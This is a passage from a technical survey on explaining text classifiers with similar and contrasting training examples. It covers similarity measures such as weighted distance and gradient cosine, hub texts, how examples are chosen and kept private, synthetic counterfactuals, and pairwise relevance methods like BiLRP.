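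The weighted distance compares contributions, the amounts *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ that the features add to the score. Comparing only the total scores would be simpler but would hide the reasons for them. A text with the features (0.8, 0, 0.47) also scores 1.79, but it has much more evidence for both classes. Its weighted distance from the query is 1.64, about the same as that of the negative text B.

The same idea works at the end of a neural network, where the final step is usually linear too. Keane and colleagues multiply each value in the network by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, then search for training cases with similar products. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) identifies one version of this method as COLE-HP. Keane and colleagues report that the neighbours tend to have the same predicted class as the query, and that features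 tend to have similar importance in both predictions. This weighting also did better than the older schemes from case-based reasoning in their tests, which used images and tables but not text.

For a counterfactual, the choice between class *c* and class *k* depends on the difference between their scores, so the corresponding weights are *w*꜀ − *w*ₖ rather than the weights towards the predicted class alone. In a two-class SVM, the single list of coefficients already serves as these weights.

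A linear classifier uses the same coefficients for every text, but in a neural network the effect of a word depends on its context. A search over words or other input features may therefore need a separate set of weights for each query. Keane and Kenny report that Park and colleagues found such local weights much better than a single global set. But Park and colleagues trained their network specifically to produce those weights, so their result doesn't directly apply to explaining an existing classifier.

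Salience methods provide local weights for text by scoring each token's importance to the prediction. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) uses these scores to represent each text as a vector for retrieval. The vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. It holds the salience scores of the text's five most important tokens, with zeros everywhere else, and is scaled to a norm of 1. Two texts have similar vectors if the classifier relied on the same few tokens in both.

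The researchers tried it on BERT, a neural network similar to RoBERTa, trained to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Among 200 misclassified comments, they found 28 whose predictions they could not understand from the text. For each one, they retrieved the five nearest factuals, which are training comments labelled with the predicted class. One harmless comment ended in a stray "ck". Its neighbours were insults whose writers had broken up swear words with punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate token, and the classifier had apparently learned to treat that token as toxic.

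| Representation | Errors for which the neighbours suggested a reason |
|---|---|
| Five most salient tokens | 22 of 28 |
| Words weighted by their association with the predicted class | 20 of 28 |
| Average of the word embeddings | 9 of 28 |
| Last layer, at the token BERT uses for classification | 6 of 28 |

Ebert and colleagues concede that the judgements are subjective and that the difference between 22 and 20 may not be significant. The low score for the last layer is more striking, and it agrees with the AGNews subclass result. Texts can be close in the last layer because the classifier assigned them the same class, even if for different reasons.

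Salience vectors don't record the order or position of words, and they are only as faithful as the salience method that produces them. Keeping only five tokens works better for toxic comments than for authorship, where a prediction may be the sum of hundreds of small contributions. A search over authorship features should therefore keep all of them.

### A trap in gradient cosine

Gradient cosine has a serious problem when the search is for counterfactuals. For logistic regression without a constant term, Hanawa and colleagues derive

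$$\mathrm{GC}(z,z')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x')$$

where *x* and *x′* are the input lists and *r* and *r′* are the residuals. A text's residual is the list of predicted class probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the place of its label. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives the first a probability of *p*. The residual is then

$$r=(p-1,\;1-p)\ \text{ for label 1}, \qquad r=(p,\;-p)\ \text{ for label 2}$$

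All residuals lie on one line, and those of differently labelled texts point in opposite directions. Their cosine is therefore 1 for texts with the same label and −1 for texts with different labels:

$$\mathrm{GC}(z,z')=\begin{cases}\;\;\,\cos(x,x') & \text{same label}\\ -\cos(x,x') & \text{different labels}\end{cases}$$

A program that picks the text of the other class with the highest gradient cosine will therefore return the least similar one. In the example above, the negative text B has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the query. A second negative text D, with the features (0, 0.1, 0.9), would have a cosine similarity of only 0.19. The gradient cosines of B and D are −0.92 and −0.19, so the program would pick D as the counterfactual, although B is far closer by every distance in this section.

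With two classes, reversing the sign and taking the lowest gradient cosine fixes the problem. This also works for two-class neural networks trained with the usual loss, because the gradient is the residual times the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, so the sign flips in the same way. With three or more classes, the residuals no longer lie on one line, and their angles affect the ranking in less obvious ways. Measures that don't use labels, such as weighted distance or cosine similarity on hidden values, avoid the problem. Hanawa and colleagues left counterexamples to later work, so their tests could not have revealed this problem.

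The formula also explains the nearly perfect score on the identical class test, since the labels enter the measure through the residuals. The residuals alone did no better than chance on the subclass test. For linear classifiers, the gradient cosine between texts with the same label is just the cosine similarity of the inputs, so the learned coefficients don't affect it. In the example, it would return C (0.98) rather than A (0.78), the same poor choice as plain distance. The measure can still pass the model randomisation test, because a change in the predicted label alone can change the ranking.

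### Hubs

Some texts, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Researchers find them by counting how many texts have a given text among their *k* nearest neighbours. The average count is always *k*, but when texts are represented by vectors with many dimensions, the counts can become very uneven, with a few hubs and many texts that are rarely a neighbour of any other text. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that this imbalance grows with the number of dimensions.

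Distances between points tend to become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with random points in 300 dimensions, where most pairs are about 25 units apart and none are closer than 20. A point slightly nearer the centre than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it is not close to any of them.

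They also looked for hubs in five language models with around seven billion parameters each. They took 50,000 snippets of 20 words from each of three collections and called a snippet a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. By Euclidean distance on the last layer, every model had hubs, from 26 to 404 depending on the model and collection. One snippet was a neighbour of 2,723 others. Most of the hubs they inspected had little in common with their neighbours in meaning. Scaling the vectors to a norm of 1 cut the number of hubs from 404 to 156 in one case but made almost no difference for two of the models.

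Hubs also occur in models built to compare sentences. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested four such models on three text classification datasets. The skewness of neighbour counts, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution, was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups but only about 1.9 on AG News. In one experiment, ten of the largest hubs were texts that were empty or contained only spaces, and each was a neighbour of more than 100 other texts. Anyone using the retrieval method should remove such texts first.

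Their best remedy combined two steps. The first makes the values in every dimension follow the same bell curve and scales each text's list of values to a norm of 1. The second, mutual proximity, replaces the distance between two texts with the probability that each is the other's nearest neighbour, given how far both are from the rest. On 20 Newsgroups, the combination reduced skewness to about 2 and the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 7% to 9%. On the other two datasets, where skewness was already low, it hardly changed the error rate. For explanations, mutual proximity seems the safer step, because the first step gives every dimension the same spread and so discards differences that the classifier may use.

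Searching within a small class makes repeated results even more likely. The training set in the Dante experiment has about 120 passages by Dante and about 2,300 by other authors. If each of the 2,300 were used as a query, each passage by Dante would be the counterfactual for about 19 of them on average, even without hubs. A hub among the 120 could be the counterfactual for hundreds, and such a hub might even be why both classifiers returned the same Latin letters. Counting how often each text is returned for other queries would show whether a striking match is specific to the query.

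### Unevenly spread representations

Neural text representations often crowd into a narrow part of the vector space, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports extremely high average similarities between invoice texts in DeBERTa, a general language model, and averages of 0.3 to 0.5 in a model trained to compare sentences. A cosine of 0.9 can therefore indicate a close match in one model but not in another. Experts should see how a training text's score ranks among those of all the training texts, rather than the raw score.

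The ranking suffers when a few dimensions with very large values dominate the similarity calculation, but a high average similarity doesn't by itself spoil it. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 language models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. In GPT-2, the worst case, a single dimension held 41% of the variance, and random pairs of sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

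No other measure usefully improved on cosine similarity for the ten models with a more even spread. For the nine crowded models, including plain RoBERTa, comparing only the rank order of the values raised the correlation with human or reference judgements by about 0.05, from an average of 0.32 for cosine similarity. The raw dot product was the worst of all 19 measures. As a quick check, Parupudi suggests treating a model as crowded if one dimension holds more than 1% of the total variance.

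Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine similarity's average on the crowded models from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had little effect. On the evenly spread models, removing the top directions slightly lowered the average. Doing this to a trained classifier is risky because the direction with the most variance in its last layer may well be the one that separates the classes, and removing it would discard the information the explanation is about. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) also notes that crowding may reflect a useful reduction to fewer dimensions rather than a defect.

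Weighting dimensions by their contributions to the prediction is a more natural remedy here. Dimensions with huge values but tiny weights in the final step then have little effect on the distance, while those that drive the prediction keep their effect. Parupudi's tests did not include trained classifiers or this kind of weighting, so the expected benefit still needs to be checked.

### Which measure to use

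Euclidean distance between contributions is the best choice for a linear classifier, for both factuals and counterfactuals. It uses the coefficients that produced the prediction, needs no labels and takes almost no computation. Gradient cosine offers no advantage over it here. If the texts differ much in length, the TF-IDF vectors should be scaled to a norm of 1 both before training and during the search.

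The choice is less clear for a neural classifier. Gradient cosine has the best test results for factuals, but a full gradient has as many numbers as the network has parameters, which is a lot to compute and store for a model the size of RoBERTa. With two classes and no constant term, using only the final layer's gradient doesn't help, because it ranks examples in the same order as cosine similarity on the last layer. Cosine similarity on all hidden layers is a reasonable alternative that needs less computation. Where single words probably drive the predictions, as in toxicity detection, salience vectors are also worth trying.

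For a neural classifier's counterfactuals, it is better to compare texts by their values in the last hidden layer, each multiplied by the difference between the two classes' final weights. Those products decide between the classes, so a small distance means that the classifier had similar evidence for both texts. This recommendation is based on the arithmetic of the final step, not on a comparative test with texts. The raw dot product and unnormalised influence functions are poor choices for either kind of example.

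## Selecting the same-class and different-class texts to show

Once a similarity measure has ranked all the training texts, someone has to choose which ones the expert will read. The simplest rule is to show the top-ranked text from the same class and the top-ranked text from a different class. This rule doesn't specify what counts as a text's class, how many texts to show, or what to do when a class is very small, mixes several kinds of text, or consists of confidential documents.

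### Given label or predicted class

Setzu et al. and *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) choose counterfactuals by the training texts' given labels, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) chooses them by the classifier's predictions for those texts.

For counterfactuals, a text's predicted class matters more than its label. Suppose a spam filter blocks a message from a bank, and the nearest training message labeled legitimate is another bank notice that the filter would also block. Because the filter would block both, comparing them can't show what would have let the first one through. The second notice is still worth showing because it suggests that the filter gets this kind of message wrong.

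The program should therefore choose factuals and counterfactuals from texts whose label and prediction agree. It can separately list close texts where the two disagree, as possible mistakes by the classifier or the labellers. Requiring agreement would probably remove few candidates in the Dante experiment, since both classifiers made very few mistakes, but it would matter much more for a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

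Selecting texts by label alone also ignores where the class boundary lies. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) kept a model's representations fixed and varied only the final classifier. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the counterfactuals changed because the class boundary had moved relative to the data. A search that uses labels and unweighted hidden values would return the same texts despite this change. Weighting the hidden values by the final classifier's coefficients makes the search sensitive to such changes.

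### How many texts, and from which classes

Showing one factual and one counterfactual keeps the reading short, but a single mislabelled text or hub can spoil the explanation. With several texts of each kind, the expert can see which similarities recur. The reading time depends on the length of the texts. Five factuals and five counterfactuals from the Latin collection would total about 2,500 words per prediction, while ten text messages take a minute to read. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) print three text messages per group in *AIDE*, a method for choosing training examples. Three to five of each kind seems reasonable for short texts, and one or two for long ones.

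When there are more than two classes, the program must also choose which class the counterfactual comes from. *Info-CELS* (2024), a method for time series, uses the class with the second-highest probability, which is a natural default because it is the closest alternative to the predicted class. Nematov and colleagues tested only two classes but suggest either pooling all the other classes or giving each its own list. Experts often have a particular alternative in mind, such as Boccaccio rather than Dante, so the program should also let them choose the class.

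For a mixed class such as "not Dante", the program could return the nearest passage by each of the four authors, since the archive records who wrote what. If the nearest passages by Pier, Benvenuto and Pietro were almost as close to the query as Boccaccio's letter, the expert would know not to read much into the choice of Boccaccio.

### Small classes and confidential texts

A small class may contain nothing close to the query. Suppose that one in a hundred texts from a class would be close enough to make a useful comparison. If the texts are independent of one another, a class of *n* texts contains at least one useful text with probability

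$$1-0.99^{\,n}$$

This chance is 18% for a class of 20 texts and 70% for a class of 120, which is about the number of passages by Dante in the training set. It is nearly 100% for the roughly 2,300 passages by the other authors. The true chance for Dante is probably lower than 70%, because many of his passages come from the same few works and resemble one another.

A distant counterfactual may therefore mean that the query lies deep inside its own class or that the other class is small. It helps to show the usual distance between two texts from different classes for comparison. If the nearest counterfactual is no closer than a randomly chosen one, the program should report that it found no close text.

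Confidential texts raise a more basic difficulty, since the method shows people the training data. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) studies attacks in which someone tries to find out whether a particular record was in a training set. One counterfactual method it describes returns a training record unchanged, so an attacker would hardly need to infer anything. Deleting names from a patient's notes may not be enough to protect them, because an unusual illness or accident can identify someone.

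If physicians are already allowed to read the notes, the program can show them without disclosing anything new. Otherwise, it can limit its search to texts the owners have cleared for release, or search a public collection and have the classifier assign the classes. Public texts can still show what the classifier treats as similar, but not what it learned from. Synthetic texts can also expose private information. NICE, a method for tabular data, copies values from real records, as DisCERN does, so its output can contain private values.

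### Nearest, typical or varied factuals

The nearest factual (same-class text) is the most similar to the query but may be unusual for its class. A typical factual, such as the text with the smallest average distance to the rest of its class, represents the class better but may have little in common with the query. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* tested class-typical neighbours with 98 participants.

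Showing several of the nearest texts brings another problem, because they may be nearly identical. When Nematov and colleagues ranked training messages by their influence on one spam prediction, the top four were so alike that the last three added almost nothing. A program can avoid this by rewarding either diversity or coverage. In *AIDE*, the diversity of a set of shown texts *S* is one minus the average similarity between them. Coverage is high when every candidate text *i* has something similar to it in the set:

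$$\text{coverage}(S)=\sum_i \max_{j\in S}\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

The two can favour different texts. Suppose the eight candidate factuals for a negative film review are four complaints about the film's length, three about the acting and one garbled text. Reviews with the same complaint have a similarity of 0.9, those with different complaints 0.3, and the garbled text has a similarity of 0.1 to everything else. If the program may show two texts, the scores are:

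| Texts shown | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Two about length | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| One about length, one about acting | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| One about length, one garbled | 0.9 | 5.6 |

A reader would want to see the two kinds of complaint, and selecting texts for coverage includes both. Selecting for diversity alone would pick the garbled text, because it is the least like the others.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested several ways of making this selection. They used three models that generate text, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, but their score would work for classifiers too. It measures how well a weighted average of the shown examples' gradients *g*ⱼ reproduces the gradient *g* of the output being explained:

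$$\text{relevance}=10\log_{10}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g-\sum_j t_j g_j\|^2},\qquad t_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j t_j=1$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over outputs, and the weights *t*ⱼ are fitted separately for each output. The score is in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB is a tenfold difference in the squared error. Replacing the weighted average with zeros would give a score of 0 dB, so a set with a negative score does worse than no examples.

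For each of 1,000 test items, the researchers ranked about 86,600 training examples. They used two estimates of influence computed from gradients, as well as BM25, a search-engine formula that scores how many words or pieces of words two texts share. They then selected ten examples in different ways. Their own method starts with the 100 top-ranked examples and repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

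$$\frac{(\Delta+1)^{\lambda}}{c^{\,1-\lambda}}$$

where Δ is the gain in coverage and *c* is a cost that falls as influence rises. With λ = 0 only influence counts, and with λ = 1 only coverage does.

| How the ten examples were chosen | First influence estimate | Second influence estimate | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 dB | −22.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
| Rank and coverage balanced (λ = 0.5) | −20.3 dB | −20.2 dB | 30.0 dB |
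| Coverage only (λ = 1) | −19.5 dB | −19.3 dB | 15.5 dB |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 dB | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |

With either influence estimate, the ten most influential examples did far worse than ten random ones. A score of −22.9 dB means the squared error was almost 200 times as large as the squared norm of the gradient. This is probably because texts with extreme gradients dominate influence rankings, and the average can't scale them down because the weights must add up to 1. Balancing influence with coverage helped a little, but the selection still did much worse than random choice.

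The good result for the least influential examples is probably an artefact. If their gradients are close to zero, any average of them is too, and they will score about 0 dB whatever they contain. Schoenegger and Roth argue instead that these examples suit an explanation meant to support the prediction, since removing them would hardly affect it, but removing any text unrelated to the prediction would also hardly affect it.

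The BM25 column is more useful for choosing factuals. BM25 doesn't use the model, yet the examples it ranked highest were by far the most relevant by a measure computed from the model's gradients. Adding coverage improved them further, particularly in sets of five or ten, while coverage alone made them worse. This suggests first finding the most similar texts and then choosing a varied subset of them. The scores may not carry over to a small archive. A score of 30 dB means the error is a thousandth of the squared norm, so the training set probably contained near-copies of many test items.

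As a check, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one more step on the selected examples and measured whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random examples did. The correlation between this effect and the relevance score was only 0.09 over all selections, but 0.58 among selections that scored above 0 dB, so the score seems informative only for sets that are already fairly relevant. They did not run a user study, and they stress that a relevant set of examples is not necessarily a faithful explanation.

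### Examples for and against a prediction

Nematov and colleagues select examples by influence and label together, which gives four groups:

| | Label matches the prediction | Label differs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support | Support by contrast |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

Which groups the user sees depends on the purpose. For a prediction that seems correct, the program shows both kinds of support. For a wrong one it shows all four groups, and for an ambiguous one it shows "support" and "oppose". Within each group it keeps only texts with unusually strong influence, then builds a set *S* that maximises

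$$\sum_{z\in S}\big(0.2\,|I(z)|+0.8\,P(z)\big)+0.5\,D(S)$$

where *I* is influence, *P* is closeness to the query and *D* is diversity. Closeness counts most, which keeps out texts that are influential merely because they are unusual.

One of their examples is a joke that in 40 years there will be "thousands of old ladies running around with tattoos". The filter classified it as spam, which matched its label. Two of the three supporting messages were also jokes labelled as spam, one about drivers and one about children who are afraid of the dark. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the labellers had treated such sayings as spam. Highlighted words would hardly have revealed this. The opposing messages, all legitimate, are less helpful. One complains about pictures on Facebook, another asks how much to spend on alcohol, and neither has much to do with the joke.

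The researchers also planted rules in the training data to see whether the examples would reveal them. They added 110 French messages, labelling 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. In *AIDE*'s explanations of other French messages, 99% of the supporting examples were French spam and 90% of the opposing ones were legitimate French messages. Plain influence functions did about as well, with 93% and 91%. *AIDE* had a clearer advantage on a less obvious rule, that short messages with a question mark are usually spam (88% and 80%, compared with 52% and 74%).

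In a study with 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, everyone agreed that contrast between the groups helped them understand the predictions. Between 60% and 81% found each group except "support" useful, depending on their expertise and the type of prediction. The participants only gave ratings, and the researchers left out rival methods because they worried that participants would guess which answers the researchers wanted, so the study can't show that the four groups lead to better judgements than a plain list of neighbours.

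In a linear classifier, similar texts with different labels have opposing gradients, the same problem that affects gradient cosine. A close text from another class will therefore usually have negative influence and belong to "oppose". An expert should treat it as evidence that the query might belong to the other class, not as a further reason to accept the prediction. This makes Nematov and colleagues' comparison of "support by contrast" to the nearest counterfactual doubtful.

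### Does the nearest counterfactual show the smallest change?

The nearest text of another class gives only an upper bound on the smallest change, as explained earlier, because the training set doesn't contain every possible text. If *T* is the training set and *f* the classifier, then

$$\min_{\text{all } x':\,f(x')\neq f(x)} d(x,x')\;\le\;\min_{x'\in T:\,f(x')\neq f(x)} d(x,x')$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the query to the retrieved text. Even this bound holds only if the program selects counterfactuals by the classifier's prediction, because the classifier may put a text selected by its label in the same class as the query.

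The gap can be large even for a classifier that simply copies the class of the nearest training text. Place a positive text at 0 on a line, a negative text at 10 and the query at 2. The nearest negative text is 8 units away, but the predicted class changes at the midpoint, 5, which is only 3 units away. With more dimensions, the boundary between a positive text *a* and a negative text *c* is the plane halfway between them, and the distance from the query *x* to it is

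$$\frac{\|x-c\|^2-\|x-a\|^2}{2\,\|a-c\|}$$

which gives (64 − 4)/20 = 3 in the example.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, 2026) study how hard it is to compute the smallest change that flips the prediction when the *k* nearest training examples vote on the class. With Euclidean distance, planes like the one above divide the space into regions, and a standard optimisation method finds the closest point in each region of the other class. They prove that this takes polynomial time for any fixed *k*, but the time grows steeply with *k*. If the distance is the sum of absolute differences, or the number of yes-or-no features that differ, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In practice, with *k* = 1, their programs handled datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes.

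For text, the easy case gives the less readable answer. The smallest Euclidean change to a text's TF-IDF weights produces another list of weights, which may not match any possible text. With features that record only whether each word is present, the answer would be a set of words to add or delete, but this is the NP-complete case, and a vocabulary usually has thousands of words. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten 4 makes the classifier label it a 9. A real 9 from the training set would probably differ from the 4 in many more pixels.

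For a linear classifier, the smallest change is easy to compute, at least in feature space. The distance from the query to the boundary is |*h*(*x*)|/‖*w*‖, where *h*(*x*) is the classifier's score and *w* is its list of coefficients. In the earlier three-feature example comparing distances, the query has a score of 1.79 and ‖*w*‖ is about 5, so the boundary is 0.36 away. The nearest negative text, B, is 0.41 away by plain distance, close to the minimum. A program could print both numbers next to every counterfactual. If the retrieved text were ten times as far away as the boundary, the expert would know that most of the differences probably weren't needed to change the class.

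### How rare close pairs are

Keane and Smyth found that good counterfactuals differing in at most two features are rare, even in tabular data. In the best of their 20 datasets, the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% of pairs differed in two features and 23% in three. In the abalone dataset, 99.9% of pairs differed in at least five.

These figures are for pairs. Each record belongs to hundreds or thousands of pairs, so its chance of having at least one good partner is higher. Keane and Smyth estimated this chance for five datasets, treating values within 1% or 2% of each other as equal. On average, about 11% of records had a good counterfactual. The limit of two features comes from psychological research on how people learn categories, and they acknowledge that it needs more testing with users.

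They also propose a remedy, a program that looks for a pair of real records that differ in at most two features, one of which resembles the query, and makes the same changes to the query. If the predicted class doesn't change, the program tries the values of those features from other records. The first step raised the share of records with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and the second raised it to almost 94%. Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, improved on this by using several such pairs at once. For datasets with more than two classes, they also required the new record to fall into the same class as the real one that supplied the changes, not just any class other than the query's.

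The scarcity is almost certainly worse for long texts. Short, formulaic texts are more promising because spammers, insurers and accounts departments send many messages that differ only in a name, an amount or a phrase. Before relying on retrieved counterfactuals, it would be worth running the same count on the archive by finding each text's nearest neighbour in another class and counting the features that differ.

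### Synthetic counterfactuals

A program that can write or edit text can produce counterfactuals that aren't in the archive. In *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, Gilo and Markovitch (2024) describe a program that first finds the nearest training text that the classifier assigns to the target class. It then looks for an edited version of the query that is an even closer counterfactual, and returns the retrieved text if it finds none.

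The edits delete, insert or replace words. A language model fine-tuned on texts of the target class suggests some of the words, and others come from lists of words that are unusually common in that class. A second language model rejects versions that are much less likely than the original. Among the remaining versions, the program continues with the one that has the lowest value of

$$(1-w)\,g+w\,h$$

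where *g* is the distance from the original text and *h* is how far the classifier's probability for the target class still falls short of the required level. The weight *w* starts at 1, so the program begins by looking for any change of class. It then halves *w* in each round and so cares more and more about small edits.

In one result, the program changed only one word of "this beautifully animated epic is never dull", replacing "dull" with "entertaining". Its edits affected about 9% of the words on average in a set of short film reviews, but 43% in Yelp reviews, which are often longer. A text with so many changes is hardly more useful for isolating a cause than a real one. MiCE, a rival method that uses the classifier's gradients, needed only about half as many edits on Yelp reviews of up to 256 words.

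*XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021) works in the opposite direction, from the real texts towards the query. It uses a neural network that turns texts into vectors and vectors back into texts. It starts with the vectors of the nearest real texts of the other class and computes points between pairs of them. Whenever the text at such a point belongs to the other class, it also tries points between that point and the query. It keeps the closest new counterfactuals and repeats the process until it finds no closer ones or reaches a set limit.

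The expert now depends on a second opaque network to explain the first. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to their own method in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* and offer an alternative, XPROB, which edits real texts using short word sequences. According to *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024), XPROB picks these texts by the cosine distance between their TF-IDF weights to avoid using another opaque model.

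Large language models can also rewrite a text on request. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared this approach with older methods on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. SST-2 contains short film reviews, and the task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. GPT-4 Turbo either rewrote the text directly or named the important words first. CLOSS, an older method, uses the classifier's gradients to help substitute words. The table shows how often the prediction changed, along with perplexity, which is lower for more natural text.

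| Method | SST-2, changed | SST-2, perplexity | QNLI, changed | QNLI, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, important words first | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

The language model wrote more natural text but often failed to change the prediction on QNLI. Much stronger models now exist, so the exact rates are out of date. However, part of the problem is that the model had no information about what the classifier relied on, and better writing alone won't solve that. *iFlip* (2026) instead refines its counterfactuals over several rounds of feedback. It measures how little a text has changed by how similar the two versions are in meaning, which seems a poor fit for sentiment, where the edit is meant to reverse the meaning.

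A failed rewrite can also be informative. If the rewritten sentence no longer answers the question but the classifier still predicts that it does, the developer has found a classifier error using an unlabelled text.

It is hard to judge from the available tests whether synthetic texts are plausible. Gilo and Markovitch asked people to rate how clearly each of 50 original texts and their edited versions was a film review, on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 3.66 and the edited versions 3.33. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a test with so few texts could easily have missed a real difference. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of plausibility, because an ungrammatical or contradictory text can still be recognisable as a film review.

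### When to use which

Synthetic counterfactuals are better for finding out which words a classifier depends on. They suit developers debugging a spam filter or sentiment classifier, where the texts are short, anyone can judge whether an edit makes sense, and invented messages are acceptable. They are also a useful fallback when a class is too small to contain anything close to the query.

Retrieved texts are better than generated ones when the expert's knowledge is about real documents. A philologist can look up who wrote a medieval letter, when and for whom, and can compare it with other sources. An invented letter has no author or date, and a program that changed a few words of Pier della Vigna's Latin might produce a phrase that no chancery would have used. These problems support Setzu and colleagues' doubts about machine-made texts. Physicians comparing a patient with earlier cases may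 similarly prefer real ones, because they can find out what happened to those patients.

The two kinds also work well together. A real counterfactual shows what a text from the other class looks like, and a small edit to the query can show which of the differences between the two texts is enough to change the prediction. The program should clearly mark the edited text as artificial, especially in an archive where someone might later mistake it for a source.

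## How an expert judges the similarities and finds overlooked ones

After reading the query text, a factual and a counterfactual, an expert still has to work out what makes them similar and whether that similarity is relevant to the classification. A program can help with the first task by breaking the similarity score into parts.

### Splitting the score into features

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each feature:

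$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_i \frac{a_i\,b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Suppose there are only three n-grams, and two texts have the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both vectors have a norm of 1, so the three terms are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, 0.6 × 0 = 0 and 0 × 0.8 = 0. Their sum, 0.48, is the similarity, and all of it comes from the first n-gram. An n-gram that is missing from either text adds nothing, so these terms are a better basis for highlighting than the small differences that Setzu and colleagues coloured in the Latin letters.

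Suppose that a linear classifier has weights of 0.01 and 3 for the first two n-grams. These n-grams add 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the first text's score. The shared n-gram hardly affects the classification, while the influential one doesn't occur in the second text. Highlighting the shared n-gram would show why the texts are close, but not why the classifier put the first text in its class. A reader who sees a coloured word next to a prediction will probably think the word is the reason for the prediction.

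The simplest remedy is to print each highlighted feature's share of the similarity next to its contribution to the query's score. Searching by weighted contributions, as recommended earlier for linear classifiers, also helps. In the example, the first n-gram would add (0.008 − 0.006)² = 0.000004 to the squared distance and the second would add 1.8² = 3.24, so the two texts would no longer be close.

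With a counterfactual, the expert mainly needs the differences. For a linear classifier, the gap between two texts' scores splits exactly:

$$h(x)-h(x')=\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

If the second text were the counterfactual, the second n-gram would account for 1.8 of the gap and the first for 0.002. Sorting these terms by size ranks the differences between the two texts by how much each contributes to the gap in their classifier scores.

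### Pairs of words in a neural network

The positions in a hidden layer have no names, so splitting a neural similarity by position tells the expert nothing. The score has to be traced back to the words, and there it depends on pairs of words, one from each text. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start with the simple case in which a matrix *W* turns each text's word list into its representation. The dot product of two representations is then

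$$y(x,x')=\sum_{i,i'} (W_i\cdot W_{i'})\;x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

where *W*ᵢ is the column of *W* for word *i*. Suppose the column for "awful" is (1, 0) and the column for "terrible" is (0.9, 0.1). A review that contains only "awful" and another that contains only "terrible" have a similarity of 0.9, although they share no words. All of it comes from that one pair.

Their method for deep networks, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes one output value and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the values that produced it, until it reaches the input. BiLRP does this for every number *m* in the two texts' representations. It then multiplies each word's share in one text by each word's share in the other and adds up the products:

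$$R_{ii'}=\sum_m R_{im}\,R_{i'm}$$

The result is a table with a row for each word of one text and a column for each word of the other. For a common type of network without constant terms, the entries add up exactly to the similarity score. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which applies BiLRP to images, describes the usual display, in which lines of varying weight connect the parts of the two inputs.

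In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) adapted BiLRP to BERT and similar networks and tested it on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to count the nouns two sentences share, so its score should come from pairs of identical nouns. The tables from BiLRP had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the expected ones, compared with 0.67 for comparing the network's token values directly and 0.62 for a simpler method based on second derivatives. The network's counts weren't perfect on new sentences, so even a flawless explanation might not have reached 1.

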